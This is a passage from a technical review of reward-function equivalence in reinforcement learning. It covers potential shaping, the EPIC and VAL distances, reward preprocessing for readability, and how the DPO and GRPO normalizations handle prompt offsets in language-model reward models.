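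The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that shapes the reward with the random policy's value function but does not average over next states. This version removes only shaping, so it isn't sound. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighted distance made up for this by giving no weight to impossible transitions and less weight to unlikely ones.

Eight of the ten best distances use VAL, but these are really only two distances counted four times each, with correlations of 0.873 and 0.870. They are duplicates because the weights change the L₁ and L₂ lengths of levelled rewards only by a constant factor.

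Nyanhongo and colleagues call VAL's advantage marginal, while Skalse and colleagues call it noticeable. With L₂ for both steps, VAL's correlation is 0.078 higher than EPIC's. EPIC's best combination, weighted L₁ for both steps, reaches 0.830, which reduces the gap to 0.043. The choice of norm matters about as much as the choice between EPIC and VAL. Even among the scaled versions of VAL, which are all STARC distances with the same guarantees, the correlation ranges from 0.707 to 0.873.

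The design of the experiment probably widened the gap in one way and narrowed it in another. Rewards had independent entries for each next state, so most of a reward's variation was irrelevant to the policy ordering, which depends on only 96 of the reward's 4,096 dimensions. VAL removes all the irrelevant dimensions and EPIC removes only 32, which favours VAL more than a typical hand-written reward would. But moving along a line between two rewards changes the relevant and irrelevant parts in the same proportion, so a distance dominated by irrelevant entries still tracks how far apart the rewards are. The experiment also measured only optimal-policy regret, so it did not test the worst-case guarantees directly.

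### Low error and high regret

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards, because this avoids training a policy. But the dataset may contain little information about the transitions that matter after training. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to an ordinary test set, since optimizing a reward changes which transitions the agent makes.

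Suppose a learned reward in the two-state world equals R except that it adds 0.2 for choosing to stay in y. If that choice makes up one in a thousand transitions in the test data, the mean absolute error is only 0.0002. But an agent trained on the learned reward moves to y and stays there, so its regret under R is a third of the range.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret for a fixed data distribution. If every possible transition makes up at least a share p of the data and the mean error is e, no single error exceeds e/p, and the optimal-policy regret is at most

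2e / (p(1 − γ)).

With p = 1/1000, the error would have to be below 0.0000125 to guarantee a loss of less than a tenth of the range. For any positive error, however small, there is a data distribution in which the faulty transition is so rare that the loss can still be large. The share p plays the same role as K in EPIC's bound.

A distance that weights all states and actions equally would reveal this fault. Under VAL with L₂, the distance between the learned reward and R is 0.51. In a large environment, however, people can only estimate the distance from samples, which may also miss the fault.

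This happened with Mirage, whose flaw EPIC, NPEC and ERC all failed to detect under expert coverage. EPIC distance tracked regret better for the four learned rewards in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues measured both repeatedly as each reward was learned and found that the two rose and fell together. They conclude that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, is informative only about the transitions that occur during the test.

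## Choosing a representative that people can read

People can use a distance to check whether a learned reward is right only if they already have the true reward, and people who need to learn a reward usually don't. Jenner and Gleave therefore proposed replacing the learned reward with an equivalent one that is easier to understand, a step they call preprocessing, and then reading the result. Fitting a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the reward also produces something readable, but the simple model usually ranks policies differently from the original reward.

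### Minimizing a cost within a class

The user of the method chooses an equivalence relation ~ and a cost J, which should be low for rewards that are easy to read. The preprocessed version of a reward r is then

r' = the reward r̂ with the lowest J(r̂) among all r̂ ~ r.

Jenner and Gleave treat rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, so the result holds for any dynamics. Their method keeps the scale fixed because their plots can show rewards of any size. If the method could shrink the reward, it could bring the quantities it minimizes arbitrarily close to zero, and there would be no minimum.

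Their first cost favours sparse rewards, where a reader only has to look at a few transitions:

J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s,a,s'))], where f(x) is |x| or log(1 + |x|).

The logarithm has slope 1/(1 + |x|), so minimizing it pushes small entries strongly toward zero but large ones only weakly, which lets a few stay large. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but the count has no useful gradient, and noise in a learned reward leaves few entries at exactly zero.

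The second cost favours rewards that change slowly along a run, so that a reader can follow the trend:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(s₀,a₀,s₁) − r(s₁,a₁,s₂))].

A reward can be readable even if it scores poorly on a given cost function. For example, a reward that takes a single value in each of two regions is dense but easy to understand. Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest minimizing several cost functions and showing the user all the results, with the lowest cost first.

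The search is gradient descent on θ, the parameters of the potential. For a sampled transition, the gradient of the sparsity cost is

f'(r') · [γ∇Φ(s') − ∇Φ(s)],

where r' is the current shaped reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The formula uses the value of the original reward but never its derivative, which is why the reward can be a black box.

### Several readings with the same cost

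All the rewards in this table are shaped versions of R, with transitions listed in the order x→x, x→y, y→x, y→y. The smoothness column uses absolute differences, with all eight two-step paths equally likely.

| Reward | Sum of \|r\| | Sum of log(1 + \|r\|) | Smoothness cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (−½, 0, ½, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (−⅔, 0, 0, −⅓) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
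| EPIC form, (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Orthogonal projection, (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Shaped copy, (0, 2, −2, −1) | 5 | 2.89 | 2.00 |

The first five rewards each have a total absolute value of 1, and no member of the class has a smaller total. The proof uses the sum of the rewards for the two moves minus the sum for the two stays. Shaping cannot change this difference, because a potential on either state adds γ − 1 times its value to both sums. The difference is 1 for R, so it is 1 for every member of the class. A reward's total absolute value is at least as large as any sum of its entries with plus or minus signs, so every member's total is at least 1. In linear programming, such a choice of signs is a dual certificate.

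The total equals 1 exactly when neither move has a negative reward and neither stay has a positive one. The reward functions that meet this condition form a triangle in the class, with the first three rows of the table as its corners. The total is the same everywhere in the triangle, so gradient descent stops wherever it enters. If the search starts with a potential of zero, it returns R when given R and the EPIC form when given the EPIC form, although the two are equivalent. The search is therefore not a canonicalization as Skalse and colleagues define it.

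Breaking ties in favour of the smallest sum of squares would make the output unique. In this example, that rule would select the orthogonal projection, which gives every transition a nonzero reward and so is not sparse, which was the aim.

Here the logarithmic cost is lowest only at R. But the other two corners of the triangle are local minima, where every small change in the potential raises the cost, so gradient descent can stop at any of the three corners.

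The smoothness cost prefers the third row, and because adding a constant does not affect this cost, (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) is just as good. Minimizing the logarithmic sparsity cost therefore tells a reader that the agent earns a point for moving from x to y, while minimizing the smoothness cost tells them that it is penalized for staying put, twice as much in x as in y. Both descriptions are correct. A reader can safely attribute a characteristic of a shaped reward to the original only if every member of the class shares it, which rules out the penalty for staying in x. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests more broadly that characteristics of the shaped reward may also apply to the original, since shaping preserves the optimal policy.

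### Results on grids and a car

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards whose simple form they knew. In a 10×10 grid, the "Goal" reward gives 1 at one corner square and 0 elsewhere, and the "Path" reward favours a diagonal route to the goal. They shaped each reward with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials. The shaped heatmaps are hard to interpret, especially the random ones, but preprocessing brought them all close to the original. The choice between absolute values and logarithms made little difference.

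Learned rewards were much harder to read. These were trained on synthetic data for the same two tasks, either from preferences between behaviours or from expert demonstrations with AIRL. Preprocessing tended to make the goal stand out somewhat more in the rewards learned from preferences, but they still looked very noisy. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true ones.

Mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, has infinitely many transitions, so the researchers plotted the reward over time during expert runs. When they shaped the true reward with two linear potentials, preprocessing with the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. With a more complicated potential, preprocessing simplified the curve but did not fully recover the true reward.

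That constant is harmless in runs that never end. But if an episode ends at the goal, the final state's potential must be zero, so the last reward has to compensate for any shift in the others. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 for every step is equivalent to a reward of 99 for the last step and 0 for all the others. If the last reward were also 0, the agent would be indifferent to whether it ever reached the goal.

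Another experiment used two mountain car rewards learned from simulated preferences. One set came from the true reward, and the other from the true reward shaped with an optimal value function, to imitate people who already reward progress. Preprocessing simplified both rewards, the second more than the first. Preprocessing for sparsity worked better than preprocessing for smoothness.

The way preferences are collected may explain this pattern. Shaping changes a short fragment's return by an amount that depends on where the fragment starts and ends, so a reward and its shaped copy can imply different preferences between fragments with different endpoints. A reward fitted to unshaped preferences is therefore unlikely to contain much shaping, which leaves little for preprocessing to remove.

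### Is the leftover noise an error?

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the mountain car curves probably reflects actual errors in the learned reward. They reason that the method produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward, so whatever it fails to remove from a learned reward is unlikely to be shaping.

A result from Skalse and Abate supports treating a difference between rewards as an error if it is not shaping. They prove that, apart from arbitrary changes to transitions the agent cannot reach from a given state, only potential shaping shifts the return of every run from that state by the same amount. Any other difference on reachable transitions therefore changes the difference in return between some runs.

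The weaker step is the claim that no shaping remains. The method did not fully simplify the most complicated of the three shaped test rewards, and the potential in a learned reward could be even more complicated. The paper shows only plots. Since the true reward was known in these experiments, a more direct test would have been to fit the learned reward as a multiple of the true reward plus a shaping term and measure what is left over.

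It is unsurprising that so much noise remained in the grids, because each heatmap shows 500 rewards, five per square, and shaping can adjust only 100 potentials. If the errors in the 500 rewards are independent and equally large, even the best least-squares fit removes only a fifth of their variance, which lowers their typical size by about 11%. A plot can therefore look almost as noisy after perfect preprocessing as before it.

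Noise that is not shaping can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the changes in the redistributed copy of R are. This cannot explain the mountain car curves, because in the standard version of that task each state and action leads to only one next state. Real errors may also be too small to matter, as with the reward learned from comparisons in the EPIC maze experiments.

Preprocessing can also make an error appear in the wrong place. Suppose a learned reward is (0, 1, 0, 0.1), which differs from R only in giving 0.1 for staying in y. The logarithmic cost is lowest at the equivalent reward (−0.2, 0.7, 0, 0). Compared with R, this reward has a penalty of 0.2 for staying in x, 0.7 instead of 1 for leaving x, and no error in y. Minimizing absolute values doesn't fix this, since every equivalent reward with the smallest total absolute value gives zero or less for staying in y.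 The leftover noise can show that an error exists, but where it appears on the plot depends on which representative the cost selects.

Some errors from demonstrations follow a more regular pattern, such as an unknown offset for each state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) recovers a score for each action from a policy trained on demonstrations, but the score is correct only up to such an offset, c(s), because demonstrations show which actions the expert prefers in a state but not how good the state is. The offset doesn't change how actions rank within a state, but it is generally not potential shaping. In the two-state world, adding 1 to every transition out of y turns R into (0, 1, 1, 1), under which the best policy switches in x and then stays in y. That policy loses a third of the range of returns under R. Shaping cannot remove such an offset, so anyone who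 trains a new agent on the score needs to know about it.

### Whether people understand the result

Jenner and Gleave based their claim that preprocessed rewards are often much easier to understand on their own reading of the plots. They did not ask users to predict an agent's behaviour or find a planted fault. Few standard tests existed at the time, and *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward.

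A small later study suggests that even very simple rewards are hard to read. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of rewards for an agent that has to find food and water in a 4×4 grid. Each reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The participants had seen an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. When shown only the two rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

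The success rate rose to 93% when participants also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's. Shaping does not affect this score as long as the runs being compared have the same distribution of starting states, so the score requires no canonical representative, though someone has to rank the runs. The study did not include preprocessed rewards, so whether preprocessing helps people choose is still untested.

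Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show the user two short runs from the same state with the average reward of each. They worry that readable representations such as preprocessed rewards can hurt performance, but preprocessing need not do so, because one can display the simplified copy and train on the original.

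Their own method is vulnerable to shaping because it accounts only for changes of scale and added constants. Shaping R with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −4 gives (0, −1, 4, 2). A user comparing a step from x to y with a step spent in x would see −1 against 0 and conclude that the reward discourages moving to y, although that is the only transition that earns any reward under R.

Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network instead of a person. Its predictions for unseen runs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. They attributed this partly to the reward, which again came from AIRL and often gave different values to apparently similar situations. Because they did not remove shaping first, some of that variation may have had no effect on the policy ordering.

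### Later work on readable rewards

Jenner and colleagues proposed the orthogonal projection later in 2022, choosing it for its mathematical properties, not its readability. Nyanhongo and colleagues cite the preprocessing paper for the point that shaping can distort any attempt to interpret a reward unless one removes it first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the framework beside methods that build a readable reward from the start, such as a decision tree or a finite state machine.

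*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a trade-off between simple rewards, which people understand, and detailed ones, which help an agent learn. Using an equivalence class of rewards can avoid this trade-off, because people can read one member of the class while the agent trains on another.

Some recent work makes the potential readable instead of the reward. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, estimate the value of a state as a linear or quadratic function of its features and use the estimate as a shaping potential. In a simulated taxi task, the learned weights indicated that having a passenger on board was a subgoal. Such weights help explain how the agent makes progress, but potential shaping cannot change which policies are better, so the weights don't show what the original reward incentivizes.

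*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) divides a language model's score for an answer among its tokens (words or parts of words) and adds the shares as extra rewards. It argues that this is potential shaping, with the running total of the shares as the potential. But at the end of the answer that total is roughly the full score, not zero, so adding the shares with a positive weight w multiplies the score by about 1 + w. Answers to a given prompt keep roughly the same ranking because their scores are rescaled, not because the extra rewards cancel, which is what makes shaping safe.

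Most interpretability research on the reward models used to train language models does not discuss shaping. Several studies avoid a simpler ambiguity, an unknown term in the reward that depends only on the prompt, by comparing only answers to the same prompt. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average score ranged from about −30 to 17 across ten models, so the researchers compared how the models ranked the answers, which does not depend on level or scale. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, derive a reward from the difference between two language models. This reward includes an unknown prompt-only term, but the term does not affect how answers to one prompt rank. Nadaf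 (2026), in *reward-lens*, traces the difference in score between two answers through the layers of a reward model, and the subtraction cancels any such term.

Other researchers look for simplicity inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward from a few active features that people can inspect, and *SAFER* (2025) uses the same kind of features to study how reward models judge safety. Jenner and Gleave had suggested that sparse features might suit some visualizations better than sparse rewards. They proposed searching equivalent rewards for one with sparse features, whereas the newer methods explain the particular reward that training produced.

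## Reward models for language models

The reward models used to train chatbots usually give a single score, r(x,y), to a whole answer y to a prompt x. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode then ends. Because there is no next state, next-state redistribution has no effect, and shaping takes a very simple form.

### Shaping becomes a prompt offset

A one-step problem has, in effect, a discount factor of zero, so the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. Since Φ can be any function, shaping can add any function of the prompt to the reward. This changes every policy's average score by the same amount. Two reward models therefore rank policies the same way exactly when one equals a positive constant times the other plus a function of the prompt.

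*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats each token as a separate step, which leads to the same result. Without discounting, the potentials of the unfinished answers cancel. If the finished answer has a potential of zero, only −Φ(x) remains.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal an offset added to all their scores, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same holds for rankings of any number of answers, and that the offset does not change the best policy under a KL penalty.

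The obvious representative subtracts the prompt's mean score:

r(x,y) − E[r(x,Y)],

where Y is an answer drawn from some fixed policy. This is the one-step version of mean-centering. When γ is zero, EPIC, value-adjusted levelling and least squares all reduce to this formula, as long as they give the answers the same weights.

### The DPO representative

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β,

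π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so removing it leaves an equivalent reward, β log(π/π_ref). DPO adjusts π until this log ratio predicts the recorded choices, without having to compute Z.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of rewards that differ by a prompt offset has exactly one member of this form. They assume β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. The derivation above shows that at least one such member exists. To see that there is only one, suppose two rewards of this form, with policies π and π', differ by an offset f(x). Then π'(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so summing over all answers gives exp(f(x)/β)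 = 1. Therefore f(x) is zero, and the two rewards are the same.

Because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, the rule subtracts

β log E[exp(r(x,Y)/β)]

where mean-centering subtracts E[r(x,Y)]. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the soft value function of the reference policy. It lies between the mean score and the highest score, approaching the mean as β grows and the highest score as β shrinks to zero.

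Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, scored 2 and 0. The mean is 1, so mean-centering gives 1 and −1. With β = 1, the soft value is log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43. Subtracting it gives the DPO representative, 0.57 and −1.43. The gap between the answers is 2 in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for other reference policies and a larger β.

| Probability of the better answer under the reference policy | Mean-centered | DPO form, β = 1 | DPO form, β = 10 |
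|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80, −0.20 | 1.51, −0.49 | 1.78, −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1, −1 | 0.57, −1.43 | 0.95, −1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.20, −1.80 | 0.09, −1.91 | 0.18, −1.82 |

The reference policy has the same role as the state distribution in EPIC. It sets the weights in the average and so selects the representative, but it doesn't change which answer has the higher reward or by how much. A score of 1.80 in the first row means that the answer is much better than what the reference policy usually writes. In the last row the same answer gets 0.20, because the reference policy nearly always writes it. Two reward models are therefore comparable after centering only if both are centered with the same reference policy.

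Unlike mean-centering, the DPO rule is not linear. Tripling the scores in the example to 6 and 0 changes the outputs from 0.57 and −1.43 to 0.69 and −5.31, rather than tripling them. The rule picks one member per class, so it is a canonicalization for prompt offsets, but it fails the linearity condition in STARC.

*MPO* (2025), a framework for combining policies that are each already aligned to a single objective, normalizes the objectives' rewards with the DPO rule. The rule makes exp(r/β) average 1 under the reference policy for every reward, so no reward can be lower than another for every answer. Without the rule, such a reward would largely determine the result when the goal is to do as well as possible on the worst-served objective. *MPO* describes the normalized rewards as having a shared scale, but the rule only gives them a shared level and does not change the gaps between answers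 within each reward.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists for every class, but not that training will find it. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training a reward in the DPO form can lower the score of an answer that means much the same as a preferred one but shares few tokens with it. An ordinary reward model scores answers from the network's internal representation of them, so it does not depend on the specific tokens in this way.

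### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Subtracting the mean only removes an offset, but the division multiplies the reward by a separate constant for each prompt. The ordering of policies is guaranteed to stay the same only if all prompts share one constant.

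Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has two answers. The better answer scores 10 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and both worse answers score 0. If the two answers to each prompt are weighted equally, the standard deviations are 5 for the first prompt and ½ for the second. Subtracting each prompt's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation gives both better answers a score of 1 and both worse answers a score of −1.

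| Policy | Better answer, first prompt | Better answer, second prompt | Average raw score | Average after centering and dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 4.05 | −0.1 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 3.45 | 0.5 |

Policy A is better under the original reward, but policy B is better under the normalized one. Normalization doesn't change the ranking of answers within each prompt, so a policy that always gave the better answer would be best under both. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and improving on one prompt can make it worse on another. With a KL penalty, the best policy would change even if it could treat each prompt separately, because the size of the reward then matters.

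In GRPO, the standard deviation also comes from the model in training, so the weight on each prompt shifts as the model improves. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with very large groups, GRPO maximizes each prompt's expected reward divided by the standard deviation under the previous policy. With groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters, so rewards of 10 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, its reward term matches that of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

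*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that the distortion between these extremes neither rises nor falls steadily with group size. For a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation shifted the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticizes dividing rewards by their standard deviation for a "question-level difficulty bias". If answers are either right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is smallest for very easy and very hard questions, so they get the most weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the weight on a small improvement in p as 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%. With large groups, GRPO then maximizes the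 average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, a result they credit to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

This can also reverse a comparison. A model that solves one question 60% of the time and another 50% of the time averages 55% and scores 1.67 on the arcsine objective. A model with rates of 98% and 10% has a lower average, 54%, but a higher arcsine score, 1.75.

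Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect from a small Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 13.9% of the training signal without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

A developer may want the extra weight. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so the simulation could not show what happens when progress on one problem hinders another, which is when the weights matter most.

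Several variants change or drop the division:

- Dr. GRPO, the method proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, subtracts the mean and stops there, which keeps the reward in its class. In experiments it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO. It also drops a division by answer length, however, so this result does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.
- DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these carry no signal. By Bay and Yearick's estimate, that is 44% of groups of eight on the mathematics problems.
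- *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) normalizes each component of a combined reward with statistics collected once, before training, from the initial model. A fixed shift and scale preserve the policy ordering of each component, though they do set its weight in the total.

Leaving out unanimous groups can also make a right answer look less exceptional than it is. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, any group of eight answers that includes a right one has a success rate of at least 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

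### How studies compare reward models

Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models by their rankings instead of their raw scores. They also tested the models on more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models therefore order about 78% of pairs of items the same way on average, and a model and the human ranking about 65%.

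Other studies also rely on rankings, correlations or choices:

- *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares a reward model built from written criteria with several neural ones. On answers from two of three language models, it agreed with the neural models about as well as they agreed with each other. On answers from the third, GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45.
- *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) correlates standardized reward-model scores with average human ratings and finds weaker agreement where the human annotators disagree with one another.
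- *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests which of two answers to the same prompt each of 17 reward models prefers. For models trained with DPO, it uses the log ratio to the reference model as the score.

Offsets don't change how answers to a prompt are ranked, but the rankings also don't show how much each prompt matters. Suppose a second reward model gives the better answers in the two-prompt example rewards of 1 and 10 instead of 10 and 1. Both models rank the answers to each prompt the same way, but policy A scores higher under the first model and policy B scores higher under the second.

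A reward distance would reveal this. For one-step problems, EPIC centers both models' scores by prompt and correlates the results across all prompts. In this example the correlation is 0.20 and the distance is 0.63, near the 0.71 of uncorrelated rewards. The calculation needs only scored answers from a shared reference policy, so it can compare two learned models without a true reward.

### When the offset matters

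Centering is harmless for ranking policies because a policy does not choose its prompts. It can matter when people filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large pool, because this also selects among prompts. For example, adding 5 to every score for one prompt can bring all its answers into the selection.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much centering worsens answer selection. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each, kept the top 30% of all answers by score, and averaged their helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Selecting by the scores of six reward models gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then centered the scores by subtracting each prompt's mean score on twelve separately generated answers. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the averages by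 0.07 to 0.33 points, because some prompts had better answers than others and centering shifted the selection away from those prompts.

The model that lost the most was trained on comparisons, which do not determine the offset. Its offsets still contained information about quality, presumably because one network scores all prompts and applies what it learns from some prompts to others. No training objective guarantees this, and score levels did not transfer reliably between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset.

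The choice of reference answers also affected which answers were selected, as expected from the table for the two-answer prompt. Answers selected after centering with six reference answers from one language model, Qwen, were rated 0.03 to 0.09 points lower than those selected after centering with all twelve, which came from Qwen and Llama.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but selected answers rated 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that compares answers only within prompts would therefore have ranked the worse model for filtering higher. It is less clear whether better filtering leads to a better language model, since a preliminary test found no difference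 between fine-tuning on the raw selection and on the centered one.

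## What remains ambiguous after shaping and scale are removed

A canonical form removes only the transformations that its rule covers. Two rewards can therefore have different canonical forms and still rank all policies the same way, or at least share an optimal policy. Even when their canonical forms match, they may rank policies differently if the environment, the discount or the episode length changes.

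### Agreement in every environment without shaping

The STARC paper's counterexample to a lower bound on regret for EPIC also shows that shaping and scale do not account for all agreement between rewards. One of its two rewards pays 1 for a failed attempt to leave x and ε = 0.01 for a successful one, and the other swaps these amounts. If the switch fails with probability p, an attempt earns on average

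p + ε(1 − p) under the first reward and εp + (1 − p) under the second.

A policy's score is this amount times the expected discounted number of attempts to leave x, so every policy's score under the second reward is the same positive multiple of its score under the first. The multiple is 1 if the switch works half the time, 100 if it always works and 0.01 if it never works. Because the multiple changes with the environment, no combination of scaling and shaping turns one reward into the other.

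This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which concerns only terms that are safe to add to every reward. The second reward equals the first plus a term F, which is −0.99 for failure and 0.99 for success. F is safe to add to the first reward but not to the zero reward, under which all policies tie. Adding F to the zero reward gives an average of 0.99(1 − 2p) per attempt, so trying to leave x is then a good idea only if the switch works more than half the time.

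The two rewards also disagree once another choice earns a reward. Suppose both also give ½ for any attempt to leave y, and the switch fails nine times out of ten. An attempt to leave x is then worth 0.901 under the first reward and 0.109 under the second. If the agent could use the switch in only one of the two states, it should choose x under the first reward and y under the second.

R has no such partners. Any reward that agrees with R in every environment can be shaped so that choosing "stay" and remaining in place gives 0 in both states. In an environment where the agent cannot leave x, all policies tie under R, whatever the actions do in y. They must also tie under the shaped reward, so all its entries are zero except the two for moving from x to y. In an environment where both actions always lead from x to y, the two actions tie under R, so those two entries must be equal. Any reward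 that agrees with R in every environment is therefore a positive multiple of R, apart from shaping. Whether shaping and scale account for all agreement across environments thus depends on the reward.

### The same best policy, a different ranking below it

Many more rewards agree about the best policy than about the whole ranking. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if some function ψ of the state satisfies

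E[R₂(s,a,S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly when action a is optimal in s under R₁. This is the Bellman equation for a best policy, with ψ as the new optimal value function. The old best actions earn exactly ψ(s), and every other action earns less. How much less is left open.

Under R, the best policy always switches. If we choose ψ = 0, the new reward must average 0 for switching, but the penalty for staying can be any size. Suppose the penalty is 1 in x and 100 in y.

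| Action in x | Action in y | Score under R | Score under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | switch | ½ | 0 |
| switch | stay | ⅓ | −133.3 |
| stay | switch | 0 | −1.3 |
| stay | stay | 0 | −101 |

The second-best policy under R is the worst under the new reward. An agent that stays in x and switches in y earns nothing under R, but under the new reward it falls short of the best score by at most 1% of the range of scores.

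Each arrow used earlier holds the advantages (a, b) of switching in x and in y relative to always staying. The policy ordering fixes the arrow's direction. Always switching is the only best policy whenever a > −b/3 and b > −a/3, so knowing only the best policy allows any direction within a wedge of about 127 degrees.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same gap exists in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. In each of these environments, some rewards have the same optimal policies but different orderings of all policies. The optimal policies do determine the ordering in special cases. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good.

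One could canonicalize this larger class too, by assigning reward 0 to every optimal action and −1 to every other action. The output belongs to the class and is the same for all its members. But the rule is not linear, it requires solving for the optimal policy first, and its output shows only which actions are optimal. It would suit someone who is sure that training will find the optimal policy.

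### Transitions the agent never reaches

Redistribution already covers transitions that are impossible because the chosen action never leads to that next state. Other transitions are possible from their starting state, but no run reaches it. Suppose the agent always starts in y and its switch is broken there. It can never reach x, so R gives zero reward under every policy. R, −R and the zero reward then rank policies the same way. If someone repairs the switch, R and −R rank policies in opposite orders.

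The STARC paper assumes that the agent can reach every state and suggests deleting any state it cannot reach. Deleting these states is harmless in a fixed environment, but it removes the reward entries that determine what the agent does if it later reaches them. EPIC keeps those entries, although in a learned reward they may not be based on any data. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the agent can reach very different states in training and in deployment, the learned reward mostly reflects the assumptions built into the learning algorithm.

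They also show that reaching the same states is not enough. For any choice of target expected rewards for each state and action, some redistributed copy of the true reward meets those targets in the new environment at every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. At each such pair, the copy has to satisfy two linear equations, one for the old expected reward and one for the target. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions give independent equations.

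Demonstrations by an optimal expert leave further ambiguity, because the expert may avoid states that it could reach. The reward in those states can take any values that do not make entering them worthwhile. For example, a reward of 1,000 in a room the expert never enters is consistent with the data if the penalty for going through the door is large enough. An agent that starts inside the room would still collect the 1,000.

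### What different data determine

These ambiguities come from the data, before anyone canonicalizes the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each common kind of data unchanged, even with unlimited samples. In the table, "noisy" choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise, and a fragment is any finite piece of a run.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
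|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | All optimality-preserving changes |
| A noisy policy with a known form and noise level | Shaping and redistribution |
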